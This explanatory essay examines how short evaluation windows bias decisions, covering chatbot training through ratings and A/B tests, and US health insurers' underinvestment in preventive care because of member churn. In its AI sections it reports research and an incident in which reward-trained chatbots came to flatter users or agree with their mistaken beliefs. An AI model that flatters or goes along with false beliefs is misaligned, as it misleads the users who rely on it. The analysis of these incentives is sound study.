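# Short evaluation windows in AI development: what they reward and which harms they miss

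## What an evaluation window is and how it can bias a developer

An evaluation window is the period over which someone measures a decision's results before judging it a success or a failure. For a chatbot's reply, the window may be the few seconds in which a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down. For a website change, it is usually a week or two of testing on users, and for a US health insurer, it is roughly the year that a member's plan runs. Some effects of a decision appear only after the window has closed, and the harmful ones are called delayed harms. For example, a user may slowly come to depend on a chatbot for company, or an insurer's member may develop a cancer that an earlier screening would have caught.

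A short evaluation window makes an option look better than it is when its benefits come early and its drawbacks come late. It also makes prevention look worse than it is, because prevention takes money or effort now and brings benefits later. AI developers face both kinds of choice, as do US health insurers, whose members often leave before preventive care has paid for itself. Economists have quantified the problem for insurers.

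### Three mechanisms

A short window can lead to bad decisions through late detection, misplaced payoff or reward selection. These problems often occur together but have different causes.

In late detection, the harm appears only after measurement has stopped. For example, someone views a house in a dry August, buys it, and finds damp in January. The buyer had every reason to care about damp, since they would have to pay for all the repairs, but they lacked the information. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety testing of chatbots has a similar gap, because it looks at what is visible at one point in time while some effects on users build up over months. A test that covers one conversation at a time cannot distinguish a single gloomy remark, which may mean little, from remarks that recur and darken over many conversations, which are more worrying.

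In misplaced payoff, the later cost or benefit falls on someone other than the decision-maker, who may be fully aware of it. For example, a landlord pays to insulate a flat and the tenant gets the lower heating bill. Economists call such a cost or benefit an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes externalities as effects on people not directly involved in a transaction. The landlord's case is mild by that standard, because landlord and tenant deal with each other and the rent could rise to reflect the insulation. It seems not to rise enough, at least in the Netherlands. *Split incentives and energy efficiency investment* (Aydın, Eichholtz and colleagues, 2026) used data on 3.8 million Dutch homes to follow households that stayed in the same dwelling while it changed from rented to owner-occupied. Gas use fell by about 2% on average, and by as much as 5% nine years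 after the change. Electricity use did not change, which is consistent with split incentives because tenants already choose their own appliances. In Germany, *Split-incentives in energy efficiency investments?* (Singhal, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences in efficiency between flats of different tenure types. A misplaced payoff is therefore a reason to expect too little investment, but the shortfall may be small.

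Reward selection occurs when a process favours whatever scores well early, including things that do damage later. In AI the process is training, which makes a model more likely to do whatever raises an early signal. University teaching is a more familiar example. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and sets the same exams for everyone taking a course. Professors who raised results in introductory calculus got better student evaluations, but on average their students did worse in the later courses that built on it. The professor who ranked lowest for lasting learning ranked sixth in student evaluations. Many US universities use such evaluations in promotion and tenure decisions. Carrell and West did not measure what those decisions do to a faculty over time, but they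 would probably fill it with people who teach for the first exam, even if nobody intended this.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Measuring for longer helps with late detection, as when the house buyer returns in winter. It doesn't help with the landlord, who already knows what insulation is worth. The remedy there is to change who pays or who benefits. For reward selection, a longer study helps only if its results are used in the selection. A university that learned how students did in later courses but still promoted professors based on student evaluations would keep getting the same kind of professors.

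### What prevention is worth to the payer

Preventive care, as Herring (2010), in *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover*, describes it, is an investment made now for an expected financial return later, and turnover among members lowers that return. A short formula captures the idea. The value V of a preventive measure to the payer is

V = −c + Σ dᵗ rᵗ bₜ  (summing over years t = 1, 2, 3, …)

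where c is the cost now, bₜ is the saving in year t, r is the retention rate (the share of customers still with the provider one year later) and d is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. The value to society is the same sum without r. When a member leaves, the saving does not disappear; it goes to the next insurer, to a public programme or to the member.

Suppose prevention costs $100 and saves $20 a year in years 3 to 12, for a total of $200, and ignore discounting by setting d to 1. At 80% retention, the chance that the member is still there in year 3 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the payer counts that year's $20 as about $10. By year 12 the chance is 7%, and the $20 counts as $1.37. Adding up the ten years gives the following.

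| Retention rate | Savings the payer expects | Net value to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the value to society) | $200 | +$100 |
| 95% | $138 | +$38 |
| 80% | $46 | −$54 |
| 53% | $6 | −$94 |

The payer breaks even at a retention rate of about 91%. Below that, an insurer that considers only its own costs will turn down a measure that returns twice what it costs. Because r and d enter the formula in the same way, a payer with 80% retention discounts future savings like an investor who demands a 25% annual return.

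The lower two retention rates in the table are realistic. *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023) gives a mean of 53% for a single insurer on the US marketplace for individual plans. In the data from *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* (Fang, Frean and colleagues, 2022), about one member in five left a large commercial insurer each year. The formula wrongly assumes that the same share of members leaves every year and that nobody who leaves comes back. Fang and colleagues found that about a third of leavers had returned within five years. At 80% retention, the formula puts 33% of members still with the insurer after five years, whereas the actual figures were 25% without a break and 35% with returners included. The 80% row is therefore probably not far off for savings around year five.

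Li calls the gap between the private and the social value an investment externality. Graves, in *Coverage Churn and Incentives for Prevention and Innovation*, calls the effect of churn (the rate at which customers leave) a "temporal externality." Someone else gets the benefit because of when it arrives. If the savings had come in the first year, the original insurer would have collected most of them.

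### The same sum for an AI developer

For an AI developer, c is the cost of making a model safer in some respect now, which might mean more testing, a later release or a version that users like slightly less. The saving bₜ becomes the later harm avoided, and rᵗ becomes the chance that the harm, if it happened, would still reach the developer. This requires that the user is still a customer, the model is still in service, and somebody can trace the harm to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that two years after release these conditions have independent chances of 60%, 50% and one in three. The developer would then expect to bear 10% of the harm.

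Requiring all of these at once is probably too strict, because a former customer can still sue and a scandal can hurt a company long after it has retired the model. The probabilities are also harder to estimate than an insurer's. An insurer can get r from its enrolment records, and a developer can count departing users in much the same way, but a figure for traceability would be mostly guesswork.

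The formula helps distinguish the mechanisms. Under late detection, the developer would bear the harm but does not know bₜ, so it in effect enters zero for every year beyond the window. Under misplaced payoff, it may know bₜ quite well but multiplies it by a small number. The formula does not cover reward selection, because it describes someone weighing drawbacks against benefits, while training responds only to the signal the developer gives it.

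### How ratings train a chatbot

Developers take a model that has learned to predict text, tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes replies to a prompt, and the company rates them using a set of reward signals. The company then updates the model to make higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals can cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

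People cannot rate every reply that training requires, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model scores each reply, and developers fit the scores so that the chance of raters preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that raters prefer it.

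*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when a developer trains a chatbot against such scores while keeping it close to its starting point. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when that does not serve them.) In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and those replies score one point higher than corrections. Training raises the share to 54% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 2. A moderate preference among raters, 73 to 27 in any one comparison, thus makes going along with the mistake the model's most common response.

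In general, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is over-represented among high-reward replies, meaning that it is positively correlated with the weight e^(β × score). If raters favour corrections, training therefore makes the model correct people more often. To test whether reward models typically favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

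So the ratings were right more often than not. But these were factual questions, and a careful rater could in principle have checked the answers on the spot. If advice goes wrong only months later, no rater can check it at the time, so the scores would probably be a worse guide. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself by subtracting a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough that training does not increase the behaviour. This requires a reliable automatic detector of agreement, and they derived the penalty mathematically without testing it in training.

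### What happens before a release

Developers then test the trained model. OpenAI's list of tests, as of May 2025, began with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talked to the model to get a feel for it. Safety evaluations mostly covered what a malicious user could do with the model and how it responded on high-stakes topics such as suicide. The most advanced models also went through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The final step was a small A/B test. The list included no study designed to follow the same users for months.

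An A/B test gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares how they respond. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the product. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The method is standard across the internet industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities, reports that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. An experiment typically lasts between three days and three months, and most last two weeks or less. The platforms care about results over a quarter or a year but cannot wait that long, so they extrapolate from early measurements.

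In medicine, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome that matters is called a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a page by the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives blood pressure as an example. Strokes take a long time to study, but many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces them, so a new trial can measure blood pressure instead. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs based on a surrogate endpoint. It accepts some surrogates on weaker evidence, as "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and further data must then show after approval whether they do.

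A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people start optimizing for it. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a platform that notices that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before, because users are responding to the notification rather than visiting out of interest. This is reward selection by a product team, without machine learning. Sigerson and colleagues note that a similar prediction problem may exist for chatbots when a developer adjusts the model or its standing instructions.

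Averages can also mislead. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that a measure taken only over active users leaves out the people a change has driven away. If 100 users click 10 times each before a change, and the 80 who remain afterward click 11 times each, clicks per active user rise by 10% but total clicks fall by 12%.

### When a short window is right

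Short windows require fewer resources, and a longer test keeps the better version from half the users while it runs. Short windows also allow quick correction. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, found that it flattered users, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The withdrawal took about a day. When a company can undo a decision that fast, and little lasting damage occurs in between, releasing early and watching closely may well be better than months of study.

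Early results are also usually right, at least about what companies measure. The workshop's participants largely agreed that effects rarely switch between positive and negative from the short run to the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. I would not generalize this result far beyond its setting.

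Two months is still short, and the experiments measure business outcomes such as activity and revenue, which may not reflect harm to users. Platforms also tend to stop tests that are going badly, so the experiments that run long enough to check are disproportionately ones that were going well.

The known reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive charging in games, and content quality. Facebook took a random group of users and switched off some of the filters that pushed clickbait down their feeds. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would have favoured removing the filters, and Facebook itself would have lost user activity in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues recommend that platforms run at least a few long experiments alongside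 the many short ones, because otherwise they can't check whether their early measurements predict later results.

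## US health insurers and preventive care

Facebook bore the loss itself when its test users became less active after two years, but a US health insurer that neglects preventive care often avoids the later costs because the member has left by then.

### Why members leave

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a new job often means a new insurer. People with low enough incomes qualify for Medicaid, a public programme, and can lose it when their pay rises. At 65 almost everyone becomes eligible for Medicare, the public programme for older people. Those who fit none of these groups can buy a plan on one of the marketplaces that opened in 2014 under the Affordable Care Act, and about 3% of the population does.

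Turnover is especially high in the marketplaces. *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California's Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees* (Wolf, Slosar and Menashe, 2022) found a median stay of 14 months among 5.4 million people who bought plans between 2014 and 2021. In surveys of people who had left, 46% had moved to an employer's plan and 24% to Medicaid, while 14% had no insurance. Most therefore left because their circumstances had changed, which an insurer can do little about.

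Employers also change insurers, which moves their whole workforce at once. Using records from Anthem, one of the largest US insurers, Fang and colleagues attributed 25% of departures from its employer plans to the employer dropping Anthem. In the other 75%, the member left the insurer, the job or both.

Turnover continues after 65, because Medicare members can choose a private plan, known as a Medicare Advantage plan. *Turnover Among New Medicare Advantage Enrollees May Be Greater Than Perceived* (2022) followed 6.5 million people who joined these plans between 2012 and 2016. Of these, 15.6% had switched insurers or returned to traditional Medicare within a year, and 49.2% had done so within five years.

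Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the paperwork. Fang and Gavazza (2011), in *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System*, report that almost half of all firms do this, as do more than 80% of firms with over 5,000 employees. These employers still pay the bills after switching insurers, so the turnover that matters for their workers is between jobs.

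### Job changes and medical bills in retirement

Fang and Gavazza treat health as an asset that a worker carries from one employer to the next. Their model has two periods. In the first, the employer and the worker jointly decide how much medical care to buy. Care improves the worker's health in the second period, h, and the worker's output f(h) rises with it. With probability q the two separate before then. The worker takes a job elsewhere at a wage v(h), and the old employer gets nothing. If they stay together, they share the whole output. Their expected joint payoff in the second period is therefore

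(1 − q) f(h) + q v(h).

Society gets f(h) either way, because the worker is just as productive in the new job. The pair therefore undervalues an extra unit of health by q × (f′ − v′), where f′ and v′ are the amounts that unit adds to output and to the outside wage. Suppose better health adds $100 to output but only $60 to the wage a new employer would pay. With a 20% chance of separation, the pair expects to gain $92, and with a 50% chance, $80. The next employer gets the rest of the $100. This loss is smaller than the one in the payoff formula for insurers, because the worker keeps part of the benefit after leaving, while an insurer loses the whole saving when a member leaves.

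The model predicts that people who change jobs often will spend less on health while working and more in retirement. A simple comparison could mislead, because cautious people may both stay in their jobs and see their doctors, and illness can end a job. Fang and Gavazza therefore used surveys that follow the same people over time. They also used instruments, which are sources of variation in job tenure that should be unrelated to a worker's health, such as plant closures.

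Workers whose job tenure (measured on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation longer spent about $500 more a year on medical care. People over 65 who had stayed similarly longer in their main job before retirement spent about $4,160 less a year. Over 45 years of work and 15 of retirement, that comes to roughly $22,250 more spending followed by $62,500 less, or $2.80 saved in retirement for each extra dollar spent during working life.

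Fang and Gavazza call this calculation very rough. It leaves out discounting, medical price inflation, and differences in life expectancy and quality of life. Discounting alone removes most of the gain, because the savings come decades after the spending. At 3% a year, the $2.80 falls to about $1.10. Losing a job can also harm health in other ways, such as by lowering income, so skipped care may not explain the whole difference in retirement. The reversal is still striking, and Medicare pays a large part of the higher bills in retirement.

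### Shopping for a cheaper policy

Workers often change insurers without changing jobs, because their employer moves the whole workforce to another insurer. In *Unhealthy Insurance Markets*, Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues (2011) attribute much of this switching to search frictions, the difficulty of finding and comparing policies. The 2008 working-paper version cites a count of 757 distinct health insurance products in Seattle alone. If employers could easily compare them all, identical policies would cost the same and nobody would gain by switching between them. Because comparison is difficult, insurers can charge different prices for similar cover, and employers switch when they find a cheaper offer.

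Cebul and colleagues estimate that frictions raise turnover by 64% for the average policy, which implies that about two-fifths of turnover would disappear without them. Frictions also let insurers charge more, which transferred an estimated $34.4 billion from employers to insurers in 1997.

Cebul, Herschman and colleagues (2007), in *Employer-Based Insurance Markets and Investments in Health*, a preliminary paper from the same project, derived what this does to prevention. Counting only the financial returns, it is efficient to keep investing in a client's health until the last dollar yields the interest rate, r. An insurer stops earlier, when the last dollar yields

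r + δ + λF(p).

Here δ is the rate at which clients leave for unrelated reasons, λ is the rate at which rival offers reach them, and F(p) is the share of those offers that undercut the insurer's own price p. With an interest rate of 3%, unrelated departures of 12% a year and losses to cheaper rivals of 8%, the insurer would demand a return of 23%. The cheapest insurer in the market loses nobody to rivals, so it would accept 15%. In this model, cheap insurers invest more in their members' health than expensive ones because their members stay longer. The empirical work in both papers concerned turnover and prices, so the predicted effect on prevention rests on the theory.

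Herring had tested the effect on prevention directly, using the Community Tracking Study, a national household survey. People who care little about prevention might also switch insurers more, so Herring used past turnover in each local market instead of comparing individuals. The measure counted only changes of insurer that resulted from job changes. Insurers could have used that history to predict how long new members would stay. Where turnover had been higher, people used significantly fewer preventive services but no less acute care. A shortage of doctors, or of time to see them, is therefore a less likely explanation, because it would probably have reduced both.

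### Hiring booms and the marketplaces

Li provides the most detailed evidence, having estimated the effect in dollars and then simulated remedies. The figures below are from the November 2023 draft, which Li has since revised.

Li studied eight services: immunizations for children and for adolescents, screening for breast, cervical and colorectal cancer, statins for cardiovascular disease, diabetes care and asthma medication. Marketplace plans had to cover all eight, and six had to be free to the member, but use was on average about 20 percentage points below government targets. One reason is that about two-thirds of consumers do not know that insurers must pay for recommended preventive services in full. Insurers can raise use by sending reminders, hiring staff to contact members overdue for a screening, and paying doctors a bonus for each completed procedure.

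These efforts seem to matter a good deal. When one insurer left Utah's marketplace in 2018, its members had to choose another, and their use of preventive services came to resemble that of their new insurer's existing members. In a broader analysis of people who switched, moving to an insurer with a prevention rate one percentage point higher raised a person's likelihood of using preventive services by 0.9 percentage points.

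Members may leave a plan because it neglects them, so to find out whether turnover changes what insurers do, Li needed variation in turnover that poor service had not caused. When employers recruit heavily, some marketplace members leave for jobs that come with insurance, so Li used changes in hiring. Li weighted national hiring rates in each industry by each state's mix of industries in an earlier year. A national boom in construction hiring, for example, should draw more people out of the marketplace in a state with many construction workers. For every 43 additional people who started new jobs, about one member left.

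Li estimates that a one-point rise in the share of members leaving the marketplace each year reduced insurers' spending on prevention by $5.31 per member, from an average of $107. It also reduced the use of preventive services by 0.78 percentage points, from an average of 65%. Both estimates are imprecise because Li had only two or three years of data by state. The 95% range for spending runs from about $0.70 to $10, and the range for use just includes zero. The spending figure is also a proxy, based on the "quality improvement" expenses that insurers report to regulators.

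Li's further checks make the result more believable than those ranges alone suggest. Hiring had no clear effect on four services that bring no later savings, such as treating colds properly and diagnosing back pain. It also did not predict preventive care among Medicare members, who mostly don't depend on a job for their insurance. People who left the marketplace and people who stayed did not differ much in health or past use of preventive care.

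Diabetes care and asthma medication, which save money fairly soon, responded to retention, while help with quitting smoking, which saves money much later, did not. An insurer is least likely to collect distant savings, and a small change in retention hardly changes that. If an insurer's annual retention rises from 53% (Li's average for a single marketplace insurer) to 54%, the chance that a member is still there after two years rises from 28% to 29%. After ten years it is about 0.2% in both cases, so the insurer has almost no reason to act either way.

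Li's result also suggests that insurers have a fair idea of the savings from prevention and of who will collect them. If they had overlooked its later benefits, a hiring boom would give them no reason to spend even less on it, as they do. Their neglect of prevention is therefore a case of misplaced payoff rather than late detection.

### What the simulated remedies did

Li then built a model of Utah's marketplace, where two insurers competed, to predict how they would set premiums and prevention spending under different rules. In the model, about 84% of what an insurer gains from a little more prevention comes from future profits. Little of the gain comes from attracting customers now, because members valued the existing level of prevention at only about $9, a tenth of one month's premium after subsidies. An insurer's expected savings from prevention fell by 28% when a second insurer was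 added to a market.

An obvious remedy for low spending on prevention is to have only one insurer. In Li's simulations for Salt Lake County, replacing two insurers with one roughly tripled annual spending on prevention, from $106 per member to between $306 and $342, depending on which insurer remained. Most of the increase came from keeping members longer. The rest came from ending free-riding, in which an insurer spends little on prevention and waits for healthy members to switch from its rival.

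A single insurer can also charge more. With only one insurer, markups rose by 11 to 17 percentage points, and the share of people with insurance fell from 65% to about 50%. Premiums fell slightly if the remaining insurer was the one better at delivering prevention, because healthier members cost less, but rose by more than a quarter if it was the other one.

The table shows Li's results for several remedies, as annual changes per person from a baseline of two competing insurers. Medical costs exclude the cost of prevention. Consumer surplus is the dollar value people get from their insurance options beyond what they pay.

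| Change | Average medical costs | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One insurer, the better at prevention | −$406 | +$48 |
| One insurer, the worse at prevention | −$167 | −$70 |
| 20 points less churn into and out of the marketplace | +$395 | −$167 |
| Required minimum of $500 per member on prevention | −$1,047 | +$208 |
| Required minimum of $700 per member on prevention | −$1,086 | +$183 |

Less churn (third row) gives insurers more reason to invest in each member, and they do. But insurers can also overcharge members who rarely switch. Premiums rise, and some people drop their insurance and then get little preventive care. For the same reason, automatic re-enrolment, which keeps members with their insurer unless they choose another, raised average medical costs and lowered consumer surplus in Li's simulations.

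A required minimum avoids this problem because insurers still compete on premiums. It also resolves a prisoner's dilemma. Both insurers would do better if both invested, since members who switched between them would arrive healthier, but each does better still by leaving the investment to the other. Minimums of up to $190 per member lowered medical costs and premiums and raised profits. Higher minimums reduced profits but continued to help consumers up to about $500. Beyond that, premiums rose by more than the additional prevention was worth to consumers.

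These predictions come from a model of one county and depend heavily on some of its assumptions. The model assumes that prevention lowers costs the following year, although the savings from cancer screening take much longer to arrive. The savings figure, $851 a year for a member who goes from no preventive care to all of it, comes from medical studies rather than Utah's records. If the true savings were less than 65% of that figure, even the better single insurer would leave consumers worse off than two competing ones. On the other hand, the model counts better health only as money saved. The ranking of the remedies is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

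### Members who come back

Annual turnover overstates how many members insurers lose permanently. Fang and colleagues found that 47% of the people who left Anthem had returned within ten years. The saving an insurer can expect in the fifth year is 40% larger when returning members are counted than when only continuous members are. Returns were more common in states where Anthem had a large market share. Only 11% to 15% of people who left at 64 or older came back within five years, compared with about a third of all leavers. These older leavers are also the closest to the age at which many preventable diseases become expensive.

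Li's simulations leave out members whom an insurer regains in another market, so they understate how much the insurer gains from prevention. Returning members are less of a problem for the measured effects, because Herring and Li observed how preventive care varied with turnover in markets where members could already come back. Their results therefore include whatever incentive returning members provide.

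A more direct test would compare insurers that can expect to regain members with insurers that cannot. Li tried this by looking at states where marketplace insurers also had a large share of the employer market, and so might keep a member who found a job. Turnover had a somewhat smaller effect there, as one would expect, but the margin of error was far larger than the difference, so the question remains open.

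### Prevention that costs more than it saves

The payoff formula assumes that prevention eventually saves money, but much of it doesn't. Blue Cross Blue Shield (2026), a federation of insurance companies, opens a report on its marketplace members by stating that "preventive care saves lives and saves money." The claim about saving lives is easier to defend than the claim about saving money. *Investing in Long Term Health* points out that some treatments, such as childhood immunization, can do both, but most treatments that offer good value for money still increase total spending. They are worth having because they help people live longer or better.

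Recent evidence from Chile shows that preventive care can improve health without an obvious saving. Boone, Celhay and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Preventive Medical Care for Managing Chronic Disease*, studied a programme of appointment reminders at 315 public clinics, using records of more than 300,000 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. Additional preventive visits led to more screening, much better adherence to medication and fewer deaths in hospital. They also led to more hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease, because doctors found complications earlier, so a payer looking only at admissions would have seen its costs go up.

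An insurer may therefore turn down worthwhile preventive care even if its members never leave. Suppose a screening programme costs $100 per member, saves $70 in later treatment and gives the member better health worth $200. The programme is worth funding for society as a whole, but an insurer that kept every member for life would still lose $30. It would turn the programme down unless members were willing to pay for it through higher premiums. Li's estimate of $9 suggests that marketplace members would pay very little, perhaps because they don't know what they are getting. In this example, the benefit the insurer fails to capture goes to the member rather than the next insurer, so better retention would not help.

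Li avoided this problem by choosing services with good evidence of later savings, and argues that insurers would not promote them voluntarily unless they expected a return. *The Role of Insurers in Health Care Spending and Production* (Handel, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for the idea that certain kinds of care at least partly pay for themselves. It found that insurers in Utah that increased their members' use of prescription drugs also reduced those members' other medical costs. Li's findings therefore hold for a favourable selection of preventive care and should not be applied to prevention in general.

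### Other reasons to hold back

Even an insurer that kept all its members might not keep all the savings from prevention. Risk adjustment pays insurers more for sicker members, so that they have less reason to avoid sick people, but this means successful prevention can reduce an insurer's income. If better diabetes care cuts next year's claims by $100 per member and the insurer's payment falls by $60 because its members now count as healthier, it keeps only $40. In Li's simulations, risk adjustment weakened prevention and encouraged free-riding. But removing it would give insurers more reason to avoid sick people.

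Insurers may also fear that good preventive care will attract high-risk customers. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that the best prevention package may appeal most to people likely to need it, and that competition can then push plans to weaken it. This happens only if high-risk customers value prevention more than others do. The effect is probably small in Utah's marketplace, where hardly anyone seems to choose a plan for its preventive care.

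Some of the shortfall may have little to do with these incentives. Handel and colleagues found that employers missed significant savings by not choosing the plans that would have reduced costs for their particular workforce. Those savings were on current workers, so churn does not easily explain why employers missed them.

### How much churn explains

Li's estimates give a rough answer for the eight services in the marketplaces. About 74% of members stay in the marketplace from one year to the next. If that rose to 94%, and each point of retention added 0.78 points to the use of preventive services, use would rise by about 16 points and close roughly four-fifths of the 20-point gap to the government's targets. The simple correlation in Li's data, without the hiring instrument, is 0.33 points per point of retention, which would close about a third of the gap. In the simulations, going from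 two insurers to one closed 63% of it. The first two figures extend a trend well beyond the changes that Li observed, and the third includes the end of free-riding as well as longer membership. About half seems a reasonable guess, though the true share could be much higher or lower.

The share is probably smaller in employer plans, where members stay longer. Medicare Advantage plans come within about five points of the targets, although half of their new members change insurance within five years. They keep members longer than marketplace plans do, but hardly long enough to explain such a small gap by itself. Medicare also publicly rates these plans on their use of preventive services, which gives insurers a reason to provide those services even to members who may leave.

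Churn explains very little about why insurers underprovide services that improve health but never pay for themselves. An insurer that kept all its members would underprovide these services too, unless someone paid it for the health gain or required it to provide the care.

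## How health systems got payers to fund prevention

Health systems have changed the rules or the payments to get payers to fund prevention, because better information does not change who collects the savings. The best-tested example is a deal for hepatitis C drugs in Louisiana, where researchers have compared the results with those in other states. The US rule that makes preventive services free to patients reaches far more people, but its effect is harder to isolate, as is the effect of published quality scores. A German plan to pay insurers for their members' health over ten years has not been implemented.

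### Requiring insurers to pay

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health plans to cover certain preventive services at no charge to the patient. Congress left much of the list to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the panel gives a service an A when it is highly certain of a substantial net benefit, and a B when it is at least moderately certain of a moderate one. Insurers must pay in full for services with either grade, of which there are more than 40, including statins, nicotine patches and screening for several cancers. Other federal bodies add vaccines and services for women and children, as Sobel, Salganicoff and Felix (2025) explain in *ACA Preventive Services Are Back at the Supreme Court*.

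The rule deals with misplaced payoff by taking the decision away from the insurer. An insurer that pays for a member's screening may still lose the savings when the member leaves, but it also gains members whose screening was paid for by previous insurers under the same requirement. The Task Force has a long-standing policy of not considering cost in its grades, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The rule can therefore cover care that improves health without saving money.

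However, the insurer only has to pay when a patient turns up, and doesn't have to send reminders or contact people who are overdue. Li's simulated remedy was stronger in this respect, because it set a minimum on insurers' spending. Germany has a rule closer to Li's that makes insurers invest directly in prevention. Reif, Schubert and Wambach (2024), in *Setting incentives right with long-term risk adjustment*, accept that such rules increase preventive activity, but point out that they give insurers no reason to choose the most effective kind.

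About 100 million privately insured Americans use free preventive services each year, according to KFF's *Kennedy v. Braidwood*. Many of them would have had the same care anyway, so the figure is weak evidence of the rule's effect. In the marketplace plans that Li studied, use fell well short of government targets even though most of the services were free. It might have been lower still without the rule, but price is clearly not the only obstacle. Mark Fendrick, a physician who helped draft the provision, told Incollingo in *The Value of Prevention* that some people avoid these services out of fear or because they are inconvenient.

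The rule also didn't change insurers' underlying incentives. In *Who Will Pay for Prevention?*, Myerson and Han (2018) found from a national survey covering 2006 to 2015 that people left private insurance plans at least as often after the Act took full effect in 2014 as before. Smokers had the most to gain from preventive care, but they left private plans or Medicaid at a 70% higher rate than non-smokers. If Congress dropped the rule, insurers would have about as much reason to neglect prevention as they did before it.

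The rule nearly lost much of its force in court. Several businesses and individuals in Texas argued that the Task Force's members held so much power that the President should have appointed them with the Senate's consent. Lower courts agreed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed them, six to three, because the members answer to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who can remove them at will and can block a new recommendation during the year or more before it binds insurers. The ruling preserved the coverage rule but confirmed that a politician has considerable control over what it covers. The Secretary chooses the Task Force's members, though the Secretary cannot force them to give a service an A or a B.

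The current Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has used that control. His department cancelled the panel's July 2025 meeting. He removed two of its leaders in May 2026 and named eight new members in September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). On 19 and 20 November 2026 the panel met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, thought the members asked the right questions about benefits and harms, but it was more worried about the process around their work. Some members said department officials had edited a recommendation on cervical cancer screening, and when they asked to reopen it for public comment, staff told them the changes were editorial. All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers.

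As of November 2026, insurers must still cover what the panel recommends. But a panel that doesn't meet can't add a new service to its list or drop one that has turned out to do little good. A draft recommendation on vitamin D and calcium has been pending since 2024. As of July 2025, the Texas plaintiffs' separate challenge to the vaccine recommendations and to those for women and children was still before a lower court.

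### Publishing a score

Insurers may also fund prevention if they would lose customers now by neglecting it. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which evaluates US health plans, publishes a set of measures called HEDIS that employers can use to compare plans. An employer can choose a plan using this year's scores, without knowing how many heart attacks each plan will prevent over the next ten years. Publishing the scores therefore rewards insurers early for care whose benefits come later, perhaps when the patient is with another insurer.

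One of the best-known measures counted the share of heart attack patients who received a prescription for beta-blockers, which reduce strain on the heart, within seven days of leaving hospital. The National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, describes a randomized trial that researchers stopped nine months early because the benefit of beta-blockers was clear. In the trial, 7.2% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 9.8% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 38 patients treated. Prescribing was therefore a good surrogate endpoint for survival, at least in patients like those in the trial.

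NCQA began collecting the measure in 1996. By 2006, according to MDedge, 98% of privately insured patients over 35 who had survived a heart attack received a prescription on discharge. On 8 May 2007 an NCQA committee voted unanimously to retire the measure. In a "eulogy" quoted in *Three for the Road* (2007), the physician Thomas Lee wrote that it was "simply no longer needed." With nearly every plan scoring 98%, the measure no longer helped anyone choose between them.

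It is uncertain how much of this was due to publication, because clinical guidelines recommended the same drugs over the same period and doctors might have changed their habits anyway.

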